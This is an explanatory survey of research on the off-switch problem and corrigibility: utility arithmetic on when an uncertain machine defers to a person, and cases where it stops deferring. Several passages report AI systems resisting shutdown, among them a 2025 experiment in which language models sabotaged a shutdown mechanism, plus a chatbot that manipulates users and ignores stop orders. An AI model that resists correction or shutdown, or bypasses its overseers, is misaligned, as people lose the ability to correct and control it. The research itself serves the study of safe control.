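Technical remedies include giving each outcome a range of values or several separate scores, but the critics' deeper point is that preferences depend on reasons. People choose the job near their parent because they think it is kind or dutiful, and a machine that learned only the choice would not learn why they made it. Utility theory also does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to compare everything on one scale. For broader systems, they propose that a machine should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. The machine would still have to infer from imperfect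 evidence what the standards require in a new case.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines three older philosophical problems into an argument whose targets include IRL and assistance games. David Hume argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be done, so records of what people choose do not settle what is good. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The third problem is that a capable machine changes the world in ways that can change what people's values mean. Someone might approve a machine's actions only because it has spent months building their trust, and a rule requiring consent may not have anticipated this. Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. A machine can keep several objectives separate to respect Berlin's point, but when it acts it has to choose one policy, and the data do not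 show how to weigh the objectives.

The argument applies to any specification that has stopped changing in response to the people it governs. Russell agrees with much of this, and the machine he proposes never stops learning. He also defines preferences more broadly than some critics suggest, so they can include a wish not to be manipulated or a wish to act for good reasons.

This answer meets some objections better than others. A machine that takes account of Bob's wish not to be manipulated has a reason not to manipulate him. It has less guidance about the reluctant poet, whose earlier and later wishes conflict, and Russell's own paper with Carroll found no objective that handles every such case. A broad definition also does not supply a common scale where people have none. Spizzirri objects that assuming a utility function is itself a judgment about values, even if the machine is uncertain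 which function is correct. Further learning changes the probability the machine assigns to each candidate on its list but does not add missing candidates. Their absence can also affect whether the machine lets people switch it off.

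## Why uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer

Suppose a machine is tidying a study and finds a stack of old papers. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting them gone, in which case shredding has a utility of 10, and a probability of 0.2 to the person still needing them, in which case shredding has a utility of −20. The person knows which is true. The machine can shred the papers at once or ask first, and the better choice depends on what it would learn by asking.

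### When uncertainty makes no difference

As in the example of the two drinks, a machine that cannot learn anything more can choose the action with the highest average utility. Shredding the papers has an average utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and leaving them alone has a utility of 0, so the machine shreds them.

The proof by Ramachandran and Amir covers problems with a finite number of states, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends it to continuous ones. If the machine gets no evidence about θ, its path through the states does not depend on θ, and the average of the summed rewards equals the sum of the average rewards:

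E_θ[Σ γᵗ R_θ(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗ E_θ[R_θ(sₜ)]

A policy's total reward, averaged over every reward function the machine considers possible, equals its total reward under the average of those functions. This is true for every policy, so the same policy is best by either measure. The main condition is that total rewards stay within fixed bounds.

A machine that reasons only from the average has an incentive to stay switched on. Shutdown brings 0 and shredding brings 4, so a person who switches it off would prevent what is, by its estimate, the better outcome. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the machine has this incentive even if no designer has programmed in a wish to survive.

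### The value of information

Now suppose the machine can ask, and the person always answers correctly. The machine shreds the papers when that is worth 10 and leaves them alone otherwise, so the expected value of asking is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. This is 4 more than the expected value without asking, and that difference is the value of the information, the most the machine should give up to get the answer.

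The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative value for an agent of this kind. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the theorem in a form that compares two quantities:

Σ P(answer) × max over actions of E[utility | answer] ≥ max over actions of E[utility]

The agent hears the answer before choosing on the left side, and chooses straight away on the right. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent can still take the action it would have taken without the answer, whatever the answer is. The left side is larger only if some answer would change the agent's choice. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. He also assumed that learning uses no resources and changes neither the available options nor their utilities.

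Expecting to learn more later can also change what a machine should do now. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a machine that will find out the true reward function later. Its best plan balances the reward it expects before then against its ability to do well afterwards. In the kitchen, a machine that doesn't yet know whether the person wants coffee or tea can heat the water, which is useful either way, but it should not put coffee in the only clean cup.

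### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let people do this. In their model, one machine can take one action, which has utility U for one person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a belief about it and aims to maximize the person's utility.

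The machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the person what it would like to do and wait, and then the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The payoffs, which the person and the machine share, are:

| Machine's move | Person would switch it off | Person would let it act |
|---|---|---|
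| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The person's decision affects the outcome only if the machine waits. Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the machine go ahead when the action has utility U. The machine's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected utility of waiting. The second is the expected utility of the machine's best choice alone, which is to act if acting has positive expected utility and switch itself off if it has negative expected utility. When Δ is positive, the machine does better by letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

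The main theorem is about a rational person, who lets the machine go ahead when U is at least 0 and switches it off when U is negative. With such a person, Δ is never negative. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to it being negative, Δ is greater than 0 and waiting is strictly the best move.

The proof compares waiting with each alternative. Waiting and acting at once have different results only when the action is bad, and then the person replaces a loss with 0. Waiting and self-shutdown have different results only when the action is good, and then the person replaces 0 with a gain. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either, and Δ is the smaller of the two advantages:

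Δ = min(P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0])

For the papers, these are 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 20 = 4, so Δ = 4. If the two possibilities were equally likely, shredding would have an average utility of −5, and a machine that couldn't ask would not shred them. Waiting would have an average utility of 5, because the person could still approve. So the chance to ask can also make a machine more useful, by letting it propose actions that would be too risky to take without permission.

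The theorem holds at any level of confidence short of complete certainty. Suppose the machine is 99% sure that the person wants the papers gone. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so Δ is small, at 0.2, but still positive. The same reasoning works when many utilities are possible. In an example of Russell's that Neth retells, an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel and treats every utility between −40 and 60 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10. Asking first is worth 18, because the person approves with probability 0.6 and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

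U can also be uncertain because the machine lacks facts about the situation. Even a machine that knew exactly what the person valued might not know that one of the papers was an unpaid tax bill. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of the result, in which either side may lack information. A machine can always leave the decision to a rational person without loss if that person knows everything it knows, but it never needs to ask if it knows everything the person does. So the original theorem depends on the person being better informed than the machine, as well as on the machine's uncertainty.

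### Why a person differs from lightning

A lightning strike can also switch a machine off, but whether it does so doesn't depend on whether the machine's plan is good. Suppose that when the machine waits before shredding, lightning cuts the power 20% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting at once. A person who always decides correctly also stops the machine 20% of the time, but waiting for that person is worth 8, because the person stops it only when shredding would do harm.

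If shutdown is independent of U, waiting is worth some fraction of E[U], between 0 and E[U], so it can never beat the better of acting and switching off. The same holds for a machine that models the person as a random part of its surroundings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game with a 2015 approach in which Nate Soares and others tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, that approach made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the machine can strictly prefer to wait because it treats the person's decision as evidence about U.

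### A machine that is certain of its goal

If the machine is certain of U, the person's decision gives it no new information about U. Suppose the machine is certain that shredding the papers is worth 10. Waiting for someone who always approves good actions is also worth 10, so the machine is indifferent between acting and waiting. If the person wrongly refuses one time in a hundred, waiting is worth only 9.9, so the machine shreds the papers without asking. A machine that is certain of its goal therefore has a reason to bypass anyone who is not perfectly rational.

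A machine without uncertainty is indifferent about whether to defer to a perfectly rational person. But Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show that if asking lowers its utility at all, such a machine never defers, however rational the person is. They advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise the machine for asking.

The person's error rate matters less to an uncertain machine, because the person also catches the machine's mistakes.

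### How many mistakes the machine will accept

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the papers are rubbish or needed. When shredding is good, the person allows it with probability 1 − e, and when it is bad, with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the machine defers as long as e is below one third. It can therefore have good reason to defer to a person who is wrong three times in ten, even though its own first guess is wrong only twice in ten. The person makes more mistakes, but many of them only prevent a gain of 10, while each of the machine's mistakes causes a loss of 20.

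Confidence makes the machine much less tolerant. If it is 99% sure that shredding is good, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting 9.7, so the limit falls to about 2%. Whenever the machine would otherwise act, the limit is

e < B / (G + B)

where G is the probability that the action is good times its average benefit, and B is the probability that it is bad times its average harm. The limit depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. Neth gives a second hotel example, in which the utility could be anything from −10 to 90. The machine is only 90% sure that the person would like the hotel, but a bad booking costs little, so B is just 0.5 and G is 40.5. The machine stops deferring once errors pass about 1.2%.

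This limit is also the point at which a refusal stops changing what the machine would choose. In the original example, if e is 0.1 and the person says no, the probability that shredding is good falls from 80% to 31%. Shredding then has an expected utility of about −10.8, so the machine would leave the papers alone even if it were free to ignore the answer. If e is 0.4, a refusal lowers the probability only to 73%. Shredding would still be worth 1.8 on average, so a machine that could ask and then decide for itself would shred the papers. By Good's theorem, asking and then deciding is never worse than acting at once, but deferring can be, because the machine gives up the option of overruling the person. Neth stresses this difference, which is easy to miss because asking and deferring lead to the same result when the person never errs.

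In some situations, the machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clearly to drive there safely. Something could be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would have great difficulty recognising the problem and responding sensibly, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. This argument is about the child's capacity to reason, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

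### Noisily rational people and bell-shaped beliefs

A constant error rate is a crude assumption, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. The original paper therefore also considers a noisily rational person. With β defined as in the earlier examples, this person lets the machine go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

(The paper uses U/β instead, so its β measures noise and is the reciprocal of the β used here.) With β = 0.1, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 27% of the time but allows an action worth −20 only 12% of the time.

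The paper also assumes that the machine's belief about U is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For such a belief,

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]

where π′ is the slope of π, or how much the chance of approval rises when the action gets slightly better. Subtracting what the machine could get alone gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

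A correction is a decision by the person that overrides what the machine would have done by itself, such as a refusal when μ is positive. The first part of the formula is what the machine gains because the person's decisions depend on U, and this gain grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second part is what the machine would lose if corrections were just as frequent but happened at random.

The belief about the papers has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. For a Gaussian belief with the same mean and spread, the results are:

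| Person | Gain from the link to U | Loss from corrections | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.74 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| β = 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The machine waits for the first two people and acts without asking in the other two cases. If its standard deviation were 3 instead of 12, Δ would be only about 0.13 even for a person who is always right. A machine with μ = 0 has no better guess of its own, so it loses nothing by accepting corrections and should wait for anyone whose approval becomes even slightly more likely as U increases.

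### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to remove the assumptions that beliefs follow a bell curve and that mistakes follow the noisily rational formula, since neither need hold in practice. They reduce the machine's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if it is good, its average utility if it is bad, and the probabilities that the person decides correctly when it is good and when it is bad.

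Let f be the rate of false alarms, in which the person blocks a good action, and m the rate of misses, in which the person lets a bad one through. With G and B as before, acting at once is worth G − B and waiting is worth

(1 − f) × G − m × B

Waiting therefore beats acting when (1 − m) × B is greater than f × G, that is, when the person prevents more harm than good. Waiting must also be worth more than 0, or the machine would do better to switch itself off.

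Separating the two kinds of error shows which people a machine would defer to. For the papers, G is 8 and B is 4, so the machine waits if 8f + 4m is less than 4, where f is the share of good cases the person blocks and m is the share of bad cases they miss. It would wait for someone who missed 90% of the bad cases but never blocked a good one, but not for someone who caught every bad case but blocked 60% of the good ones. At 99% confidence the condition becomes 9.9f + 0.2m < 0.2, so the decision depends almost entirely on false alarms. A confident machine would therefore bypass an overcautious supervisor much more readily than a careless one, which is the opposite of what many people would want from a safety measure.

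The five numbers are enough only if the chance of a mistake does not depend on how good or how bad the action is. Suppose a good action is worth either 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the person blocks half of the actions worth 1 and none of those worth 19. Waiting for this person's decision yields 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.75 on average, but multiplying the average approval rate of 0.75 by the average utility of 10 gives only 7.5. The formula therefore understates the value of deferring to people who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Weighting each possible mistake by the utility it loses, as the original definition of Δ does, corrects this.

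Wängberg and colleagues fit irrational people into standard game theory by treating someone who errs as a rational player with the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The objection does not affect the calculation, because with two options the wrong choice is always the one that minimises utility, whatever caused it. More importantly, they point out that the machine in the 2017 model never learns anything about preferences from behaviour, although learning this way is the third of Russell's principles.

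The signalling-game paper fills this gap. The person first makes a series of choices, such as between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the machine uses them to form a belief about the person's utility function. The machine then has a new recipe and can use it, keep the old one, or let the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, the machine has no reason to bypass them. If the person sometimes errs at random, the machine defers only if it is uncertain enough about the person's utility function.

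In each of 1,000 simulations, the machine saw 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred, which follows from the theorem and would have been true with any data. Machines that kept a distribution sometimes deferred, and three ways of computing the distribution led to similar decisions, although two were approximations. This failure to defer matters in practice because ordinary neural networks, including most reward models, also give a single estimate. A machine that relies on a single estimate can be quite wrong about the person and still calculate that asking has no value.

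### The cost of too much uncertainty

Uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer, but making a machine as uncertain as possible would make it useless, even though it would stay under control. Suppose a person wants only one of 20 possible drinks, and past mornings have made coffee 95% likely. A machine that uses this evidence proposes coffee, and the person approves 95% of the time. A maximally uncertain machine accepts refusals just as the first one does, but it picks a drink at random and is right one time in 20, so it rarely makes a drink.

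Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a milder version of this. A designer builds a machine for customers whose preferences vary, and the machine gets one noisy reading of what its own customer wants. The designer can make the machine more uncertain by programming it to treat the reading as noisier than it is. The machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that kept increasing Δ but reduced the machine's value to the customer.

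Designers should therefore aim for accurate uncertainty, since overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct and underconfidence makes it ineffective. The researchers also found that the loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from, and they expect oversight to be harder to maintain as machines face more complex decisions. A machine choosing one proposal from thousands has to know a good deal about the person before any of its proposals are worth approving.

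## When an uncertain machine stops deferring

The proof that an uncertain machine should defer to a rational person assumes that the machine's list of possible rewards includes the true one, that the person knows something the machine does not, and that asking carries no penalty. Researchers have built examples in which one of these assumptions fails and the machine calculates that it should bypass the person.

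### Errors in the machine's list of rewards

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ, and they tell the machine which action to take. A correctly programmed machine infers θ from the order and obeys.

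One time in ten, however, the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine is just as uncertain about θ as the correct one, but its formula values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's value of 1. It therefore treats an order to play safe as a mistake, whatever θ is, and takes the risky action. The person loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so the person would be better off without the machine.

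Adding an off switch does not help, because shutdown is worth 0 and the faulty machine ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. Carey then considers a machine hard-coded to shut down when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can now order the safe action and switch the machine off if it does anything else. This earns 1 from a correct machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

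This protection fails if the machine can act in a way that gives the person no chance to press the switch. Carey tries two remedies. If the designers offer a large reward for shutting down, even the correct machine shuts itself down and does no work. If the reward instead equals what the machine would expect from carrying on, the machine stays within reach of the switch when avoiding it would slightly reduce its expected reward, but not when avoiding it would bring a small gain, such as spare parts from the switch itself.

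An incomplete list of rewards can have the same effect as a sign error. Suppose the machine in the study considers only two possible values for shredding the papers, 10 and 2, when the true value is −20. With β = 0.1, a person would refuse 27% of the time if the value were 10 and 45% of the time if it were 2. Each refusal shifts the machine's belief towards 2, but no number of refusals can bring the expected utility of shredding below 2, so the machine always calculates that it should shred the papers without asking.

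A machine could protect itself against such errors by checking how well its model predicts the person's behaviour. Even if shredding were worth 2, the probability of ten refusals in a row would be only about 0.0003, which strongly suggests that the list is wrong. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed such a test in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). The machine follows orders for a fixed number of steps, then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If so, it starts to act on its own inferences; otherwise it keeps obeying. This test would catch the incomplete list and, if Carey's game were repeated, the sign error.

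Carey objects that some errors do not affect the predictions. Suppose the machine represents both filing papers and shredding them as "clearing the desk". It watches the person file papers every evening, predicts this perfectly, passes the test and then shreds everything. If it confuses shutting down with another action in the same way, it may ignore shutdown orders permanently. Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small, simple module whose code programmers can verify, and that the machine should have a slight incentive to keep this module working. Carey thinks a machine built this way can still learn what people value.

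### A machine with nothing left to learn

A machine with a correct list can also stop deferring, because what it learns reduces the value of asking. Suppose the machine sometimes sees the person throw away old papers, and the person is four times as likely to do this if they want the present stack gone as they are if they still need it. As before, the machine starts with an 80% probability that shredding is good.

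| Times the machine has seen this | Probability that shredding is good | Value of asking someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 1 | 94% | 1.18 | 11% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.31 | 3% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.08 | 0.8% |

Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, has a page on this called "problem of fully updated deference". A machine that is uncertain about what it should aim for has a reason to stay on and observe people until it knows everything their behaviour can reveal. After that, it has no further reason to defer. This is a problem for designers who hope the machine will accept shutdown because people know more than it does about what its aim should be.

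The machine can stop deferring while it is still uncertain about what the person wants. A refusal is informative only if the machine could not have predicted it. A machine that expects a refusal has already taken it into account, so if shredding still has the highest expected utility, the refusal does not change that.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the machine has learned. If its list of rewards and its model of the person are both correct, it may be right to treat a late refusal as a mistake. Russell also expects that the machine will never finish learning, since people's preferences change and new situations raise new questions.

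This reply works less well if the machine's model is wrong. Carey points out that a machine with the wrong reward function does not converge on the truth as it learns. It can become confident in a mistake and stop deferring when people most need the off switch.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

Garber and colleagues use a game about deleting files to show what can happen when each side has private information. A person wants to delete some files from a computer that runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The machine has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, the person and the machine share these payoffs:

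| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the code does not run, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the machine always asks before running the code, so the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

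They can do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The machine therefore runs legacy code without consulting a perfectly rational person who wants the same thing it does. The disadvantage is that legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0, which the person would have prevented if they had known.

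In this game, if the machine told the person which code it has, the person would stop both harmful combinations. The machine would then always ask, and the average payoff would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can report everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational person. But a partial improvement in communication can make the machine ask less often. For any given number of possible messages, they construct a game in which allowing the machine one more message changes the best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking.

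Giving the person more information can also reduce deference. In a second version of the game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine does best to ask every time. The person agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the machine does best to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. The person then refuses only on version 1.0, where code B would have a payoff of −5, and the average payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. If the machine always asked this better-informed person, the average payoff would be only 7/6.

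The reason is that a question can act as a signal. If the machine asks only about code B, the person can infer from any question that it has code B. This helps a person who can distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1, because they can block the one disastrous combination and allow the others. It helps little if they can't, because code B has a negative average payoff across the two versions and they would refuse anyway. But the signal works only if the machine does not ask about code A.

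Garber and colleagues found that taking information away from the machine can reduce deference too. Similar results hold even when the person ignores what the machine's question implies and decides only from what they can see. So designers cannot assume that a machine will defer more when the person knows more or the machine knows less.

Although all these policies maximise a payoff that the person shares, the researchers worry that the payoff function may leave out part of what the person cares about, in which case bypassing the person to maximise it may do harm. They do not know how often games like these arise in practice. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person and a machine with the same tastes can still disagree about what to do if they have different beliefs about the world, a related problem that they leave to future work.

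### The cost of asking

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on assuming that asking for feedback has no downside. If it does have one, the machine should ask only when the benefit is greater. Suppose interrupting the person reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5. In the example of the papers, the machine would ask at first, when asking is worth 4, and again after seeing the person throw papers away once, when asking is worth 1.18. After the second time, asking is worth only 0.31, so the machine would shred the papers without asking.

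The utilities a machine learns from comparisons have no natural unit, so it is not obvious how much utility to deduct for each message. Benavoli and colleagues set the deduction as a fraction of the value of what the person already has. Deferring takes one more message than acting at once, so the machine defers only if its uncertainty makes that extra message worthwhile.

The small burden of asking a question matters most when a machine makes many small decisions. Suppose it makes 1,000 a day and calculates that each has a 0.1% chance of doing harm valued at −20. Asking about a decision is then worth 0.02. If the burden of each question is 0.05, the machine never asks. This is sensible by its own estimate, because the questions would add a burden of 50 a day and prevent losses of only 20. But if the true risk is 1%, the losses are 200 a day, and because the machine never asks, it gets no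 refusals that could reveal the error.

The calculation should still account for the person's time, which is valuable, since a machine that ignored it would interrupt constantly. The one-round game also leaves out an incentive that arises over time. Benavoli and colleagues mention the philosopher Elliott Thornley's observation that a machine may accept a worse outcome now so that it can manipulate the off switch later.

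### Machines that avoid information

Neth argues that a machine may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem on free information, and so may not value learning.

A machine may stop deferring if it uses a range of probabilities when it has too little evidence to settle on one, and judges each action by its lowest expected utility across that range. Suppose shredding some papers is worth 10 or −5 with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2.5. The machine could leave a note first, but it has no idea whether the person would read it as "May I shred these?" or "Do you still need these?" Whether the person answers "yes" or "no", the probability that shredding is good could then be anything from 0 to 1. At worst, shredding would be worth −5, so the machine would leave the papers alone and get 0. Because it foresees this, it prefers to shred the papers without leaving a note.

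A machine may also doubt that it will interpret the answer correctly. Taking a correct answer to mean its opposite does as much harm as getting a wrong answer, so the limit on the error rate is the same whether the machine or the person makes the mistakes. In the original example, the machine prefers not to ask if it expects to misunderstand more than a third of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues reply to several criticisms of this kind. They argue that a machine can use precise probabilities to learn about imprecise preferences, so designers can keep using ordinary Bayesian learning. Exact Bayesian updating is too slow for large problems, but they consider approximate updating better than ignoring uncertainty. They concede that it is still unclear how a machine should update its beliefs when even the list of possible situations changes.

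Neth's second argument is that even a machine that does value learning may not expect to learn the person's true preferences, for example because the person makes mistakes or lies. Benavoli and colleagues prove that in their model the person always does best by reporting their choices honestly, because the machine uses the reports to serve them. They expect that deception could arise with several people and machines. An honest person can still make mistakes, so the limits on how many errors a machine will tolerate still apply.

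### Options that a person cannot rank

Some apparent mistakes come from forcing people to choose between options they cannot rank. Suppose the machine proposes a new filing system that is 4 points better for speed and 2 points worse for privacy. If the person gives speed a weight of w and privacy a weight of 1 − w, they prefer the new system when w is above one third. If they have no settled weight, and the one they use varies from day to day around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, they accept the proposal about 80% of the time. A system that was 1 point better on both counts would have the same average advantage, but they would accept it every time.

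A machine that assumes a single utility function interprets the changing answers as noise. In a model by Benavoli and colleagues, forced choices can make a person who has made no mistake seem to err at random, and a machine with no uncertainty about utility never defers to such a person. They consider the usual method of training language models on comparisons "flawed from the start", because it generally does not let people say they cannot choose.

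Their remedy is to allow that answer and have the machine learn several utility functions at once. In a simulation with two utility functions and 100 choices among 60 options, their program recovered both functions, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the order of the options. One action then beats another only if it does better by all the utilities, with no trade-off between them. The researchers prove that if the person is rational, neither acting at once nor doing nothing ever beats waiting.

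This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's, in which waiting is strictly the best choice for an uncertain machine. A machine that cannot rank waiting against acting needs another rule to choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided machine takes no action, so the safety of their design depends partly on this rule.

### Conditions for safe shutdown

Much of this work asks when a machine would want to defer. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start instead from the behaviour that would keep a person safe, whatever the machine's reasons for it. They give three conditions:

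- **Obedience:** the machine shuts down completely whenever the person tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that carrying on would be worse.
- **Caution:** shutdown would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 stands for an acceptable outcome.

They prove that if all three conditions hold, the person's expected utility cannot fall below 0. Whenever carrying on looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient machine complies, so the person gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, the person gets at least that value on average. The person's expected utility is therefore at least the value of shutdown, which caution keeps at 0 or above.

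The third condition prevents a machine from making itself indispensable. Suppose a machine has taken over a building's heating, so that keeping it running is worth −10 to the person but switching it off in winter is worth −30. A vigilant person would keep it running, so even a perfectly obedient machine could make them worse off than if they had never installed it.

Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could steer the conversation so the user does not realise they would be better off leaving, which violates vigilance. It could also open a new chat window after the user tells it to stop, which violates obedience. Testers can look for such behaviour without knowing how the chatbot works internally.

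The conditions do not rule out every kind of manipulation. A machine could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still keep it running because the overall result was good. The conditions also require someone to supervise the machine all the time, which may not be practical.

### Designs that do not rely on uncertainty

Telling a machine to accept shutdown may not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over what users write. These models were not built to be uncertain about their rewards, so the experiment does not test the off-switch theorem,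 but it suggests that machines need a more secure basis for accepting shutdown than an instruction.

One approach is to reward the machine for complying with shutdown orders. If compliance is worth 50 and a task is worth at most 20, the machine will give up one task to comply, but it will resist if shutdown would prevent three tasks worth 60. An infinite reward would not work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the machine could no longer tell a good task from a better one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend a lexicographic utility, in which the machine first compares actions by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

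They recommend building this priority in, because a machine might learn it incorrectly from examples. If the training data did not record when people wanted shutdown, and most of the examples favoured it, the machine would learn to always seek shutdown. Strict priorities can also have absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. A machine whose first priority was never to kill anyone could not drive a car, because every trip risks a fatal accident. The researchers think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot.

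*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the idea to five ranked values. In order of priority, the machine should wait for approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task well. Each value has its own score, and the machine maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Waiting scores 1, while acting without approval or shutting itself down scores −1. The weight on waiting is so large that no gain on the lower values can make up for not waiting. This requires a limit on how much any task can be worth.

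Nayebi proves that such a machine always waits in the one-round game of Garber and colleagues, whatever each side knows and even if the person makes mistakes. In the file deletion game, always waiting would reduce the average payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the machine could not communicate. But Nayebi's version allows truthful messages, so the machine could report which code it has and raise the payoff to 2.

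A machine that always waits can still do harm if the person approves bad actions. Nayebi can prove that people benefit on average only by assuming, as Carey and Everitt do, that the person is vigilant and that shutdown is safe. If the machine learns its five scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation in the one-round game grows at most in proportion to the errors. A sign error in the score for waiting would defeat this design too. But that score depends only on whether the machine waited, so programmers can check it much more easily than a model of everything a person wants.

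Nayebi also extends the proof to several rounds, but only if each safety margin exceeds 2M × γ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score the machine can get in one round. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one step ahead would then count for less than a ninth of the same reward now, so the theorem does not cover machines that plan far ahead.

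Nayebi expects existing measures of honesty and side effects to work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but thinks agents that work for hours will need better data. If an attacker rewrites the machine's values, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It is feasible, however, to check whether the machine misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

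Thornley has proposed another approach, in which the machine's own preferences are incomplete. It compares only histories of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up to run for longer. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this can reduce performance and that the machine treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

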